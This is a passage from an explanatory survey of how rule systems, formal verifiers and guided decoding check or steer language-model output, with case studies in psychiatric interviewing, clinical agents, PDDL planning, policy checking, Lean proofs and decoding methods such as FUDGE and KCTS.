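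Agreement on order was lower than agreement on relevance both times, though the two figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different statistics (Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha). Process knowledge is supposed to add order, but psychiatrists who shared a written guideline still disagreed about order fairly often. A checker that accepts only one order will sometimes reject a sequence that a competent psychiatrist would use.

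Finally, a paraphrasing model expanded the set to 800,000 data points, about 1,250 for every question the psychiatrists had read. The paraphrases give the generator varied wording to learn from but add no clinical judgement.

### Four scores for every candidate question

Given the previous question, a language model proposes candidates for the next one. ProKnow's algorithm gives each candidate four scores and picks the candidate with the highest total:

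- **Model probability.** This is the probability that the language model gives the candidate after the previous question. An ordinary model would use nothing else.
- **Order.** The program compares the candidate's tag and rank with those of the previous question.
- **Knowledge base.** The program measures how similar the candidate is to concepts in a mental health knowledge base, which draws on the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and other questionnaires.
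- **Safety lexicon.** The program compares the candidate's words with a list of terms that a clinician would connect with the condition. For anxiety, these include "agitation", "sweating", "panic attacks" and "Prozac".

The model receives a penalty for candidates that score below a threshold, so the scores can also affect its training. None of the four formulas includes the patient's answer. If a patient denies feeling nervous, a clinician will not ask how often it happens, but a score that depends only on the previous question cannot reflect the denial.

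Using all four scores produced better questions for the patient who had lost interest in things, such as how long they had struggled with the loss of interest. Roy and colleagues also use the complaint that later appeared in the CREST proposal, about trouble concentrating on the newspaper or television. T5, a general language model that they had trained to write questions, generated two questions about sleep and then two offers of information about sleep disorders. With the added scores, it generated questions about how many hours the patient slept, whether they were tired despite sleeping a lot, how long the difficulty had lasted and whether anyone had diagnosed a sleep disorder. A clinician could do much more with the answers to these questions. However, they don't follow the order in the data, which starts with yes/no questions and moves on to frequency, causes and remedies. Neither version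 generated a question about concentration, which was the patient's complaint.

### What the 89% and 96% measure

Roy and colleagues report that the added scores made questions 89% safer and reduced ordering errors by almost 96%. They designed the measures behind both figures. The safety measure counts the terms in a question that do not match the safety lexicon, so lower is better. A second measure rates how well the question matches clinical concepts, from 1 to 3. The rank error runs from 0 to 1 and rises when questions come in the wrong order.

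They also added the scores one at a time. The table gives the results for T5 and QG-T, a model they built.

| Scores in use | T5: off-list terms | T5: concept match | T5: rank error | QG-T: off-list terms | QG-T: concept match | QG-T: rank error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model probability only | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 1.32 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| + order | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 1.32 | 1.0 | 0.0007 |
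| + knowledge base | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.0001 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.0007 |
| + safety lexicon | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.0001 | 0.133 | 1.27 | 0.0007 |

Each score improves its corresponding measure, except that the order score left T5's rank error at 0.0001. The other two measures do not change. This is good evidence that the algorithm does what its designers intended, but weak evidence of safety, because the same lexicon both selects the questions and marks them. A program that prefers questions with listed words will produce them whether or not they are safer for patients.

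The lexicon is also a crude standard. It favours "Do you feel irritable?" over "Do you feel easily annoyed or destructive?" because "destructive" is not on the list. That may be the right choice, but a list that includes "Prozac" as a safe word does not distinguish "Are you taking Prozac?" from "Why not stop your Prozac?" Roy and colleagues say that experts would need to validate this way of judging harm.

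The 96% reduction also started from a small error. In the main comparison, the unaided models had rank errors between 0.006 and 0.0134 on a scale that goes up to 1, so removing nearly all of that error may make no difference that a patient would notice. The baselines are also inconsistent. T5's unaided rank error is 0.008 in the main results but 0.0001 in the ablation, where the order score had nothing left to improve. QG-T's is 0.006 in the main results but 0.1 in the ablation.

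The printed algorithm also contradicts the text. Its fourth step selects the question that shares the *fewest* words with the safety lexicon, but the text describes those words as the safe ones. A program that followed the formula would increase the number of off-list terms, yet the number fell from 2.5 to 0.2. The formula is probably a misprint, and the program presumably minimised the words outside the list. The sample word lists also seem to be swapped, with "feeling blue" under anxiety and "petrified" under depression. Anyone reusing the method would have to resolve these points first.

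Roy and colleagues say that 82% of the generated questions were safe, explainable and in line with the guidelines, and that the other 18% were bad outcomes. The abstract instead presents 82% as an average improvement over ordinary models, which is a different quantity. Many of the failures came from the order score. It assigned rank 2 to both "Do you feel nervous?" and "Do you feel nervous often?", although the first is a yes/no question and belongs at rank 1. The program infers the rank from the wording and makes mistakes when the wording varies.

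Some systems are still measured against the guidelines they contain. *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* (2026) tested a system that contains the TG18 guidelines for acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. The system scored 96.7% on assessments that follow those guidelines, compared with 82.3% for general surgeons, 78.7% for gastroenterologists and 71.0% for emergency physicians. It applied TG18 more consistently than the doctors did, but a study of patients' outcomes would be needed to find out whether the doctors who departed from TG18 were mistaken or had good reasons.

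### Rules that a model cannot skip

ProKnow adds its order score to other scores, so a fluent question can still get the highest total if it comes at the wrong time. A newer system, *MediSkill-Evo* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026), gives some rules absolute priority. In it, a language model plays a doctor while other programs play the patient and return test results. At every turn, the doctor can ask a question, request a test or give a diagnosis with a treatment plan. It sees only the results of tests it has requested.

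Before the model writes anything, a program checks whether a *process rule* applies. Each rule specifies a trigger, an action that the rule requires or forbids, and a condition that ends the obligation. If a rule requires an action, the program carries it out without input from the model. Otherwise, the model writes three candidate actions. Ordinary code then removes any that cite an unavailable result, leave out part of the final plan, or propose treatment without the necessary safety checks, such as a check for allergies.

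A *critic*, which is a language model with a scoring prompt, rates the remaining candidates from 0 to 1 on several qualities. In a normal turn, the weights are 0.24 for process, 0.22 for support from the evidence, 0.18 for safety, 0.14 for diagnostic specificity, 0.12 for sparing use of tests and 0.10 for triage. A candidate rated 0.8 on every quality gets a total of 0.8, but if it repeats a failed test, it loses 0.5 and gets 0.3. This is similar to ProKnow's sum, except that candidates that broke a hard rule have already been removed.

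If no candidate is safe enough, the model tries again under the same rules. If it reaches the limit on attempts, the system stops and hands the case to a human. To review the final plan, a separate call to the model lists the dangers in the case before it receives the proposed diagnosis. Language models acting as auditor, rewriter and certifier then deal with any conflict between the plan and the facts of the case.

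MediSkill-Evo, using Qwen3.6-Flash, correctly diagnosed 69.0% of 300 simulated encounters derived from hospital records, compared with 64.0% for the best of six other agents. Its rate of critical failures, such as missing an emergency, was 16.3%, compared with 28.7% for the best competitor. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the failure rates were 33.0% and 47.0%, although another agent was slightly better at diagnosis.

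Removing parts of the system shows how much the process rules matter. On 100 of the cases, the full system had critical failures in 13%, compared with 36% for a version without the process rules and 30% for a version with no stored knowledge. The version without process rules still had a collection of clinical strategies, and it covered 60.7% of the appropriate treatments, compared with 36.5% for the version with no stored knowledge. It probably failed more often because a model with more treatments to suggest also has more opportunities to suggest one too early. Wu and colleagues ran each version only once, so the gap between 36% and 30% could be chance, but the gap between 36% and 13% is too large to dismiss.

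Another experiment directly tests whether the agent asks suitable screening questions. A program withholds a warning sign from the patient's record until the agent asks one. Over 30 such cases, MediSkill-Evo scored 92% for finding the sign and acting on it, compared with about 58% for the next best agent. But across all 180 cases in this set, which also cover other kinds of difficulty, a plain agent without stored knowledge had fewer critical failures than MediSkill-Evo (1.1% compared with 2.8%).

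The system learned these rules from 700 training encounters, reviewing each case afterwards with the correct answers and the automatic evaluator's feedback, so they are not a professional procedure in the sense that the PHQ-9 is. Wu and colleagues state that "required" means required by the benchmark, and that in real use a learned rule should remain advisory until a guideline or an expert policy supports it. The same language model played the doctor and, in a separate role, the evaluator, and no clinician checked the scores.

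One result suggests that the rules fit the test closely. MediSkill-Evo covered 98% of the required questions about the patient's history, while no other agent with the same model covered more than 13%. In one encounter that Wu and colleagues print in full, the agent asks a young woman with acute abdominal pain about medicines, allergies, alcohol, tobacco, drugs, travel, family history and pregnancy all at once. These questions cover nearly every point on the evaluator's list, but a patient in pain might not answer them all properly.

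### How much power should the procedure have?

Developers have to decide what happens when the procedure and the model disagree. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 clinical studies that combine a language model with rules, a knowledge graph or another explicit structure. It sorts the systems into four patterns by how much authority that structure has over the output. The gains in the table are measured against each study's own baseline and cover the 14 studies that reported one.

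| Pattern | Role of the rules or graph | Median gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Processes facts that the model extracts, without checking them | 9% | 7.7–9.9% |
| Rule-guided generation | Shapes the prompt or the options, but cannot reject the answer | 16% | 3.1–82.0% |
| Knowledge retrieval | Supplies facts before the model answers | 26% | 3.7–125.6% |
| Iterative validation | Rejects the answer and makes the model try again | 40% | 5.3–60.5% |

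In iterative validation, the model drafts an answer and a program checks it against the rules. If the program finds errors, it adds them to the prompt and the model writes a new draft. After a fixed number of failures, the system abstains. MediSkill-Evo fits this category because its rules can block an action.

Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that performance improves with the authority of the rules. This is plausible, but the medians are weak evidence for it. The 40% median seems to come from four studies that used different tasks, measures and baselines, with gains of about 5%, 20%, 59% and 61%. In the study with the 20% gain, a system with diagnostic rules for sleep disorders reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step. Written rules nearly determine the answer in such a task, so a checker that has the rules has an unusual advantage. Developers may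 well choose strict validation for these tasks, in which case the task explains part of the gain.

The review also contradicts itself in places. The text rates all 21 studies as having a high risk of bias, but its table gives that rating to only six. The largest gain, from a system that sorts patients' messages by urgency, is 125.6% in the text and 226% in the table. The table's figure matches the scores reported for that system, which rose from 0.27 to 0.88.

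A hospital can also leave the decision to a doctor. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on patients' risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. Its checker can add notes to a report but never blocks or rewrites it. Four checks in ordinary code compare the report with the predicted risk, the patient's measurements, the trends in those measurements and the sources it cites. In a fifth check, a language model judges whether passages from the American Diabetes Association's 2026 guidelines support the recommendations. The physician sees any discrepancy next to the original data and can accept or override the finding.

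Shueh and colleagues planted errors to test it, such as a claim that a patient's blood sugar was rising when the record showed it as stable. The coded checks caught all 12 errors and raised no false alarms on 12 clean cases. The language model caught 16 of 20 unsupported recommendations and raised no false alarms on 20 supported ones. In three of the four misses, it answered "uncertain", which the program counts as a pass. Counting "uncertain" as a warning would have caught 19 of 20, but might have raised some false alarms. The cases were few and all synthetic, so the rates in a working clinic could be quite different.

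DIASENTINEL uses its guideline mostly as a store of facts. Its checks can detect a recommendation that the guideline does not support, but none of them detects when the report omits a recommendation that the guideline calls for.

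## What can formal verifiers guarantee?

DIASENTINEL's most dependable checks were written in ordinary code. A *formal verifier* is a program that applies this kind of check to a whole output, testing whether it satisfies a *specification*, a set of requirements written in a language with exact rules. For example, a program with a timetable and a list of appointments can determine with certainty whether an itinerary misses a connection.

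### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never passes an output that violates the specification, and *complete* if it never rejects an output that satisfies it. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) includes a real example of the difference. In one of its tests, a model must find a time when several people can meet. The answer key listed only one time per problem, although some problems had several. A verifier that used this key would be sound but incomplete, because it would reject other times that suited everyone. Gundawar and colleagues instead used a check that accepts any valid time.

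The terms "sound" and "complete" also apply to a whole system of generator and verifier. The system is sound if every answer it returns satisfies the specification. Returning only answers that a sound verifier has accepted ensures this, however bad the generator is. The system is complete if it finds a valid answer whenever one exists. Completeness also depends on the generator, since the verifier cannot accept an answer that the generator never proposes.

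A sound verifier guarantees only that an output meets the specification. In another test, a language model plans a trip using a database of flights, restaurants and lodgings. GPT-4o-mini put a visitor to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in the "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". The verifier flagged the stay as shorter than the room's minimum. It did not flag that the Pratt Institute is in New York, apparently because the database places the room in Myrtle Beach. The same room could pass on a longer trip.

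A specification can also leave out part of the goal. In a third test, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible in one day, but the verifier checks only that each meeting is feasible. It would pass a plan to see one friend when there was time for six.

### The model proposes and the critics test

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general design for such systems, called LLM-Modulo. They argued that language models could not plan reliably or check their own plans, but were good at suggesting candidate plans for something else to check.

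Their main examples are planning problems in PDDL, a formal language that describes actions by their preconditions and effects. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting position to the goal. A program called VAL can check a plan step by step, confirming that each action's preconditions hold and that the last step reaches the goal.

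In LLM-Modulo, the model reads the problem, writes a plan and, if necessary, converts it into the format each critic requires. *Hard* critics, such as VAL, check the plan's correctness, and the plan must satisfy all of them. *Soft* critics judge matters such as style, and can be language models because the guarantee does not depend on them. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again until the hard critics accept a plan or the loop reaches its limit. The criticism can be just "try again", a single error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair.

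People take part outside this loop. An expert reviews the domain description that the critics rely on, which a language model can help draft, and the user fills in gaps in the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop partly because someone who keeps prompting until the plan is right may unknowingly supply the answer.

The main alternative to LLM-Modulo is to have the model translate the problem for a conventional planner to solve. Where such a planner exists, it is hard to beat. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), the planner Fast Downward solved every problem in the standard Blocksworld and logistics sets, in about an eighth of a second each. LLM-Modulo is more useful for problems that no planner's language can fully express, because developers can add a critic for one requirement without building a solver for all of them.

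### What the critics added in 2024

GPT-4 alone solved about 35% of standard Blocksworld problems. Kambhampati and colleagues report that with criticism from the verifier VAL, a language model solved 82% within 15 rounds, and 70% of logistics problems. When the actions and objects in Blocksworld had misleading names, it solved only about 10%. VAL works equally well regardless of the names, so the drop came entirely from the language model.

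Gundawar and colleagues tested three models on four kinds of scheduling, with up to ten rounds of criticism. GPT-4o's score rose from 3% to 40% on planning trips between European cities and from 56% to 83% on calendars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 4% to 25% on travel itineraries. On calendars, GPT-4o-mini did worse when told only that the proposed time did not work, but naming the first conflict helped about as much as naming all of them. Asking for several candidates in each round helped much more. With several candidates, GPT-4o-mini scored 87% after ten rounds, compared with 62% without them.

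Valmeekam and colleagues then paired verifiers with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. The last column of the table, calculated here for comparison, shows the share of problems the model would solve in *n* attempts if it learned nothing from the criticism. That share is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming every problem has the same chance *p* of being solved on each attempt.

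| Task | Problems | o1-preview alone | With verifier | Rounds | Retries without criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 110 | 24% | 98% | 7 | 85% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 55 | 13% | 44% | 7 | 61% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 50 | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99% |
| Travel itineraries | 180 | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% |
| Trips to ten cities | 200 | 4% | 16% | 4 | 15% |

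Real problems differ in difficulty, so plain retries would solve fewer than the last column shows. The Blocksworld result exceeds even that overestimate, which is good evidence that the model used the criticism. The Sokoban result is well below the estimate, probably because the model could not solve some puzzles however often it tried. The smaller o1-mini gained much less on both, reaching only 10% on the long Blocksworld problems and 13% on Sokoban.

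*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem about loops of this kind. Suppose a program has to pass through four stages, from writing code to a final proof of correctness, and each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. The expected number of attempts per stage is 1/δ, so the total is 4/δ, or about 13 attempts if δ is 0.3. As long as δ is above zero, the loop finishes with probability 1. Dantas and colleagues confirmed this in over 90,000 simulated trials, but the simulations used the same assumptions as the theorem, so the agreement is not evidence of how real models behave. In Sokoban, δ seems to have been close to zero for many puzzles.

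A plan verifier such as VAL also can't certify that a problem has no solution, which requires a different kind of proof. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with goals that no plan could reach. It recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. VAL would reject all 54 plans, so a user of the combined system would never see them. But the loop would then run until it used up its budget, as it does on a hard problem that has a solution.

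### Current models plan well without critics

Language models can now plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new problems in eight domains. Its Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, while older tests had used at most five. The models had no tools and one attempt at each problem, and VAL checked the plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best conventional planner, with half an hour per problem, solved 234.

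Replacing all the names with random strings now reduces performance much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, although GPT-5's total fell to 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often identified a familiar domain, such as Sokoban, from its structure. In the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems in total, so memory of similar problems cannot explain most of its success.

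Extra components may therefore add little to the strongest models on easier problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a PDDL-based pipeline on PlanBench, an older and easier benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% with or without the pipeline. GPT-5-mini improved from 77% to 92% with it, and GPT-5.4 also gained a good deal and reached 100% on three of the four tasks.

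The guarantee is still useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and some of the valid plans ran to hundreds of steps. A person reading a plan that long would probably miss a single illegal move, but VAL always distinguishes valid plans from invalid ones.

### Ordinary prose has to become logic first

These planning problems came with formal descriptions. Most text that people want to check does not, so a program must translate it before a verifier can check it. In LINC and Logic-LM, two systems from 2023 that *Safe* (2025) describes as prominent examples, a language model translates a problem into logic and a symbolic program solves it. Amazon offers a commercial checker of this type, Automated Reasoning checks. According to *VERAFI* (2025), it implements an approach that Bayless and colleagues published in 2025. A language model turns a written policy into rules in SMT-LIB,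 a standard language for logic solvers, and each rule has a plain-language version beside the formal one.

Suppose a company's policy states that full-time employees may take parental leave after a year. A chatbot tells someone who has worked there for two years that they qualify. The translated rule might be

(full time AND months ≥ 12) → eligible

and the known fact is that months = 24. To test the chatbot's claim, the solver looks for a case in which the rule and the fact hold but the claim is false. If there were none, the claim would follow from the policy. Here there is one, because the employee might work part time. The solver then looks for a case in which the rule, the fact and the claim all hold. If there were none, the claim would contradict the policy. Here there is one again, so the policy does not settle the question until someone asks about the employee's hours.

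A fact checker gives the same three-way verdict. As with a knowledge graph, the errors arise in the translation. If the model writes OR instead of AND, the solver will produce a valid proof that the employee is eligible, even though that answer may be wrong.

Testing does not reliably expose such mistakes. For a full-time employee with two years' service, both versions of the rule give the same verdict. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites recent work in which Singh and colleagues train a separate model to detect wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Most readers would take the policy to exclude part-time employees, but even the version with AND doesn't rule them out. If the chatbot told a part-time employee that they qualified, the solver would report the claim as unsettled when it should report a contradiction.

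One remedy is to have a person approve the formal rules, but people find this hard too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studies the formal rules that determine who can use which files and services in a cloud system. Language models explained these rules fluently but misjudged what they allowed. People reviewing changes to the rules were 39% accurate on the hardest part of the task, and 93% accurate when they had a tool that works out which requests the rules allow and describes them in readable form. Approval by a reviewer without such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a translation is right.

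Another remedy is to give the model less to translate. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) translates requirements into temporal logic, which expresses what must happen before or after something else. A learned component first produces an intermediate form, and a fixed procedure that preserves its structure then converts it into logic. Only the first step can distort the meaning. For legal texts, *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) warns that the translation's reliability depends critically on how the developer prompts the model.

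Some researchers state the limits of their guarantees. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) translates computer programs into the language of an established verifier, and an agent searches for a proof in that language. The verifier checks every proof, but the paper does not call the process end-to-end verification, because no proof covers the translations. *LEANGUARD* verifies whether an agent's next action complies with a policy that people have reviewed, and states that the guarantee depends on the formal policy and on trusted inputs.

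Formal verifiers are further from being able to check free text on open-ended subjects. *Building Trustworthy AI* (Al Machot, Horsch and Ullah, 2024) proposes having a model answer in triples and testing these with logical rules. For example, the rules could check whether a battery material recommended for high temperatures can withstand them. The paper describes the design but reports no experiments.

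### Why mathematics is the favourable case

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and results already proved. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, so a model can guess freely and the kernel will reject any invalid step.

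OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication, released on 24 November 2026, shows what such a check covers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the obvious way takes about *n*³ operations, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI's proof establishes that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how OpenAI packaged the proof for checking. A short file defines the permitted calculations, counts each operation as one unit, defines the exponent and states the theorem. A tool called Comparator then tests whether the long formal proof establishes exactly this statement from Lean's three standard axioms. A reader can therefore learn what the proof establishes from the short file instead of the 111-page manuscript.

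Even here, the specification differs from the prose. The manuscript allows division, but the Lean file permits only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Maier considers the difference small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. The manuscript also gives a minimum number of operations, *n*^(9/4)/2, for every size of matrix, but the Lean theorem does not cover this bound.

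Anyone with the files can repeat the check. On 5 December, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported that Go Check Yourself, a small independent site, had rebuilt 592 Lean modules from the release. Two separate checking programs, one in C++ and one in Rust, accepted them. By contrast, in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts that had no formal proofs, after a sign error was found.

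The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has a similar history. It says, roughly, that any polynomial of low degree that stays between 0 and 1 on strings of bits, and varies enough, must depend noticeably on at least one bit. This implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on most random inputs for yes-or-no questions. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. The company Physical Superintelligence announced the 2026 proof, with a complete formalisation in Lean, in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). After Lean had established that the theorem was true, four researchers at MIT and Stanford worked through the argument and rewrote it in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) to explain to human readers why it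 is true.

Mathematics suits a verifier partly because the specification can be much shorter than the output. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and no person will read them all or needs to. For ten proofs that OpenAI released in August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that anyone checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. By contrast, the specification for a biography of Marie Curie would be a list of the facts of her life, at least as long as the biography.

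A proof also contains all the evidence that the kernel needs. The claim that Curie taught in Paris can't be derived from axioms, so a checker has to rely on a record made by someone who observed it. A formal verifier could find contradictions within a biography, such as a prize dated before the winner's birth, but it would pass a consistent biography of someone who never existed.

### Verifiers that a model writes

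Language models can do some of the skilled work of writing a verifier for each new task. Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the critics for their scheduling tests. After small corrections, such as fixing function calls, the critics worked as well as the existing ones. The requirements were already known, so the model only had to turn them into code.

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) handles tasks for which nobody has written down the requirements. It starts from a set of model answers, each with a label for right or wrong. A language model writes several small sets of Python functions, each of which tests one property of an answer. The program applies every set to the labelled answers and gives it a score:

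F1 + α × exploration − β × size + γ × feasibility

F1 measures agreement with the labels. The exploration term favours sets that the search has rarely tried to improve, and the size term penalises long ones. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong answers, and 0 otherwise. The program picks the set with the highest score and shows the model examples of its mistakes. The model diagnoses the faults and writes up to three revised versions, which join the pool. After 20 rounds, the program returns the set with the best F1, breaking ties in favour of the smaller set. The final sets contain one to six functions.

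The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for two of the five models that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used to write verifiers. The search used answers from GPT-4.1. The "transfer" columns give the finished sets' scores on answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4: first draft | After search | Transfer | Gemini 3.1 Pro: first draft | After search | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
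| AIME (mathematics) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 46.7 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 38.6 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| ComplexFuncBench (function calls) | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The scores after the search are somewhat inflated because they come from the same labelled answers that guided the search. The transfer scores are a better test, and most of them hold up well, except for GPT-5.4's set for function calls, which fell from 85.1 to 49.7. Its first draft also scored 49.7 on transfer, as did the first drafts of three other models. This would happen if all of them gave every answer the same verdict, in which case none of the improvement from the search transferred.

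None of these sets of functions is a sound verifier. The functions are ordinary code and always give the same result for the same input, but the requirements they test are guesses from examples. The most common type checks the format or structure of an answer, and a wrong answer can be perfectly formatted. The functions also depend on a small translation step, in which a language model extracts items such as the final answer or the equations.

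They can still be useful. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave GPT-4.1 the best set for each benchmark as tools and instructed it to run at least one function on a draft before answering. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME, from 39.0% to 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, and from 61.7% to 63.3% on ComplexFuncBench. The largest gain was on IFBench, from 34.7% to 51.7%, probably because the model can see fairly directly from a failed check there what to change.

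## How can a verdict change an answer without retraining the model?

GPT-4.1 performed better when it ran AutoPyVerifier's functions on its drafts, although its weights stayed the same. A verdict can steer a trained model before each token, after each sentence, or after the whole answer. Checking early can stop an error before the model builds on it, but the checker has only a fragment to judge. The checker has complete claims to judge if it waits, though a mistake may by then have shaped everything that follows it.

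### Reweighting every token

*Guided decoding* adjusts the generator's probabilities for the next token before the program selects one. The adjustment follows from Bayes' rule. For a prompt *x* and a text *y*,

P(y | x, grounded) = P(y | x) × P(grounded | x, y) / P(grounded | x)

The denominator is the same for every *y*, so it does not affect which texts come out ahead. An evaluator with knowledge *k* can estimate the second factor. If *f(y, k)* is its estimate of the probability that *y* is grounded in *k*, then

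P(y | x, grounded) ∝ P(y | x) × f(y, k)

The generator writes one token at a time, so *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) applies the rule at each step. It multiplies each token's probability by the evaluator's estimate for the text so far plus that token, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the generator has just written "Marie Curie taught at" and is considering three names, each treated here as a single token.

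| Next token | Generator's probability | f | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| the Sorbonne | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Cambridge | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The right answer moves from second place to a clear first. But the rule can do this only if the generator already gives the right answer a reasonable probability. If the generator had given Oxford 0.79 and the Sorbonne 0.01, the Sorbonne would end up with about 0.08.

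Yang and Klein designed the method for style and topic, not facts. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete Shakespeare's couplets with the right metre and rhyme. It never succeeded unaided, but succeeded 44% of the time with guidance. Given a line ending in "fear", it wrote "That's pretty clear", using "pretty" to fill the syllables before the rhyme. This works because *f* predicts whether the *finished* text will meet the requirement. The method needs the generator's token probabilities and an evaluator that divides text into the same tokens, but not the generator's weights. Success is not guaranteed, because *f* is an estimate and the program considers only the 200 most likely tokens.

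### Judging half a sentence

"Marie Curie taught at" is neither supported nor unsupported, so a checker trained on complete claims can't give it a sensible value of *f*. Yang and Klein trained their evaluator on the beginnings of labelled texts, and gave each beginning the label of the whole text. For facts, this can give a correct beginning the wrong label. If the Curie sentence is labelled "ungrounded" because Oxford is wrong, then "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" gets that label too.

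*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) labels each token instead. The label is 1 before the first unsupported token and 0 from that token on. In the Curie sentence, the label changes to 0 at "Oxford". Later words get 0 even if they are correct, because nothing written after "Oxford" can make the whole text grounded again.

Such labels would be tedious to write by hand, so Choi and colleagues generated them. One method pairs a response with an unrelated passage and labels every token 0. The other also swaps the passage, but it cuts the response at a random point, has a language model finish it with settings that encourage unusual words, and labels only the new ending 0. Some of these endings must contain harmless words, so the labels are somewhat noisy.

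A token can also look fine and still lead towards an error. KCTS therefore explores several continuations before committing to a token, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Starting from the text so far, the program repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

average groundedness + c × P(token) × √N / (1 + n)

where *n* counts the visits to that branch, *N* counts the visits to its parent, and *c* sets how much the program favours branches it has seldom tried. At the end of the branch, it adds the generator's likeliest next tokens, scores the partial text with *f*, and updates the averages back to the start. After a fixed number of rounds, the most visited token becomes the next word, and the search begins again from there.

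Choi and colleagues tested this on Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, in conversations about Wikipedia topics. Every prompt included the correct passage. The scores come from UniEval, an automatic judge, and have a maximum of 100.

| Method | Groundedness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt only | 75.7 | 71.7 |
| FUDGE | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| Tree search with the older labels | 83.9 | 74.5 |
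| New labels, no tree search | 87.9 | 70.3 |
| KCTS (new labels and tree search) | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Same model, retrained for the task | 95.2 | 76.4 |
| ChatGPT, passage in the prompt only | 96.2 | 57.6 |

Tree search barely helped with the older labels but added about four points with the new ones, so the quality of *f* seems to matter more than the amount of searching. Three people rated 100 responses and also found KCTS better grounded than the plain model (2.37 versus 1.95 on a three-point scale), though two of them co-wrote the paper. Guiding only the first five tokens raised groundedness to 85.9, well over half of the full gain, apparently because a grounded opening keeps the rest of the response grounded.

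These results are now mostly of historical interest. Retraining the same small model worked better on both measures, and ChatGPT was better grounded even without guidance. However, KCTS beat ChatGPT on one automatic measure of factual consistency for news summaries, 85.4 to 80.6. These tests don't show how much guidance would add to a 2026 model, or how well it would work when a search program supplies the wrong passage.

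### Decoding methods since 2025

KCTS's output became less natural as it became more grounded. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this trade-off as a general problem of decoding with outside knowledge and proposes CoDe, a method intended to improve both qualities without extra training or a second model.

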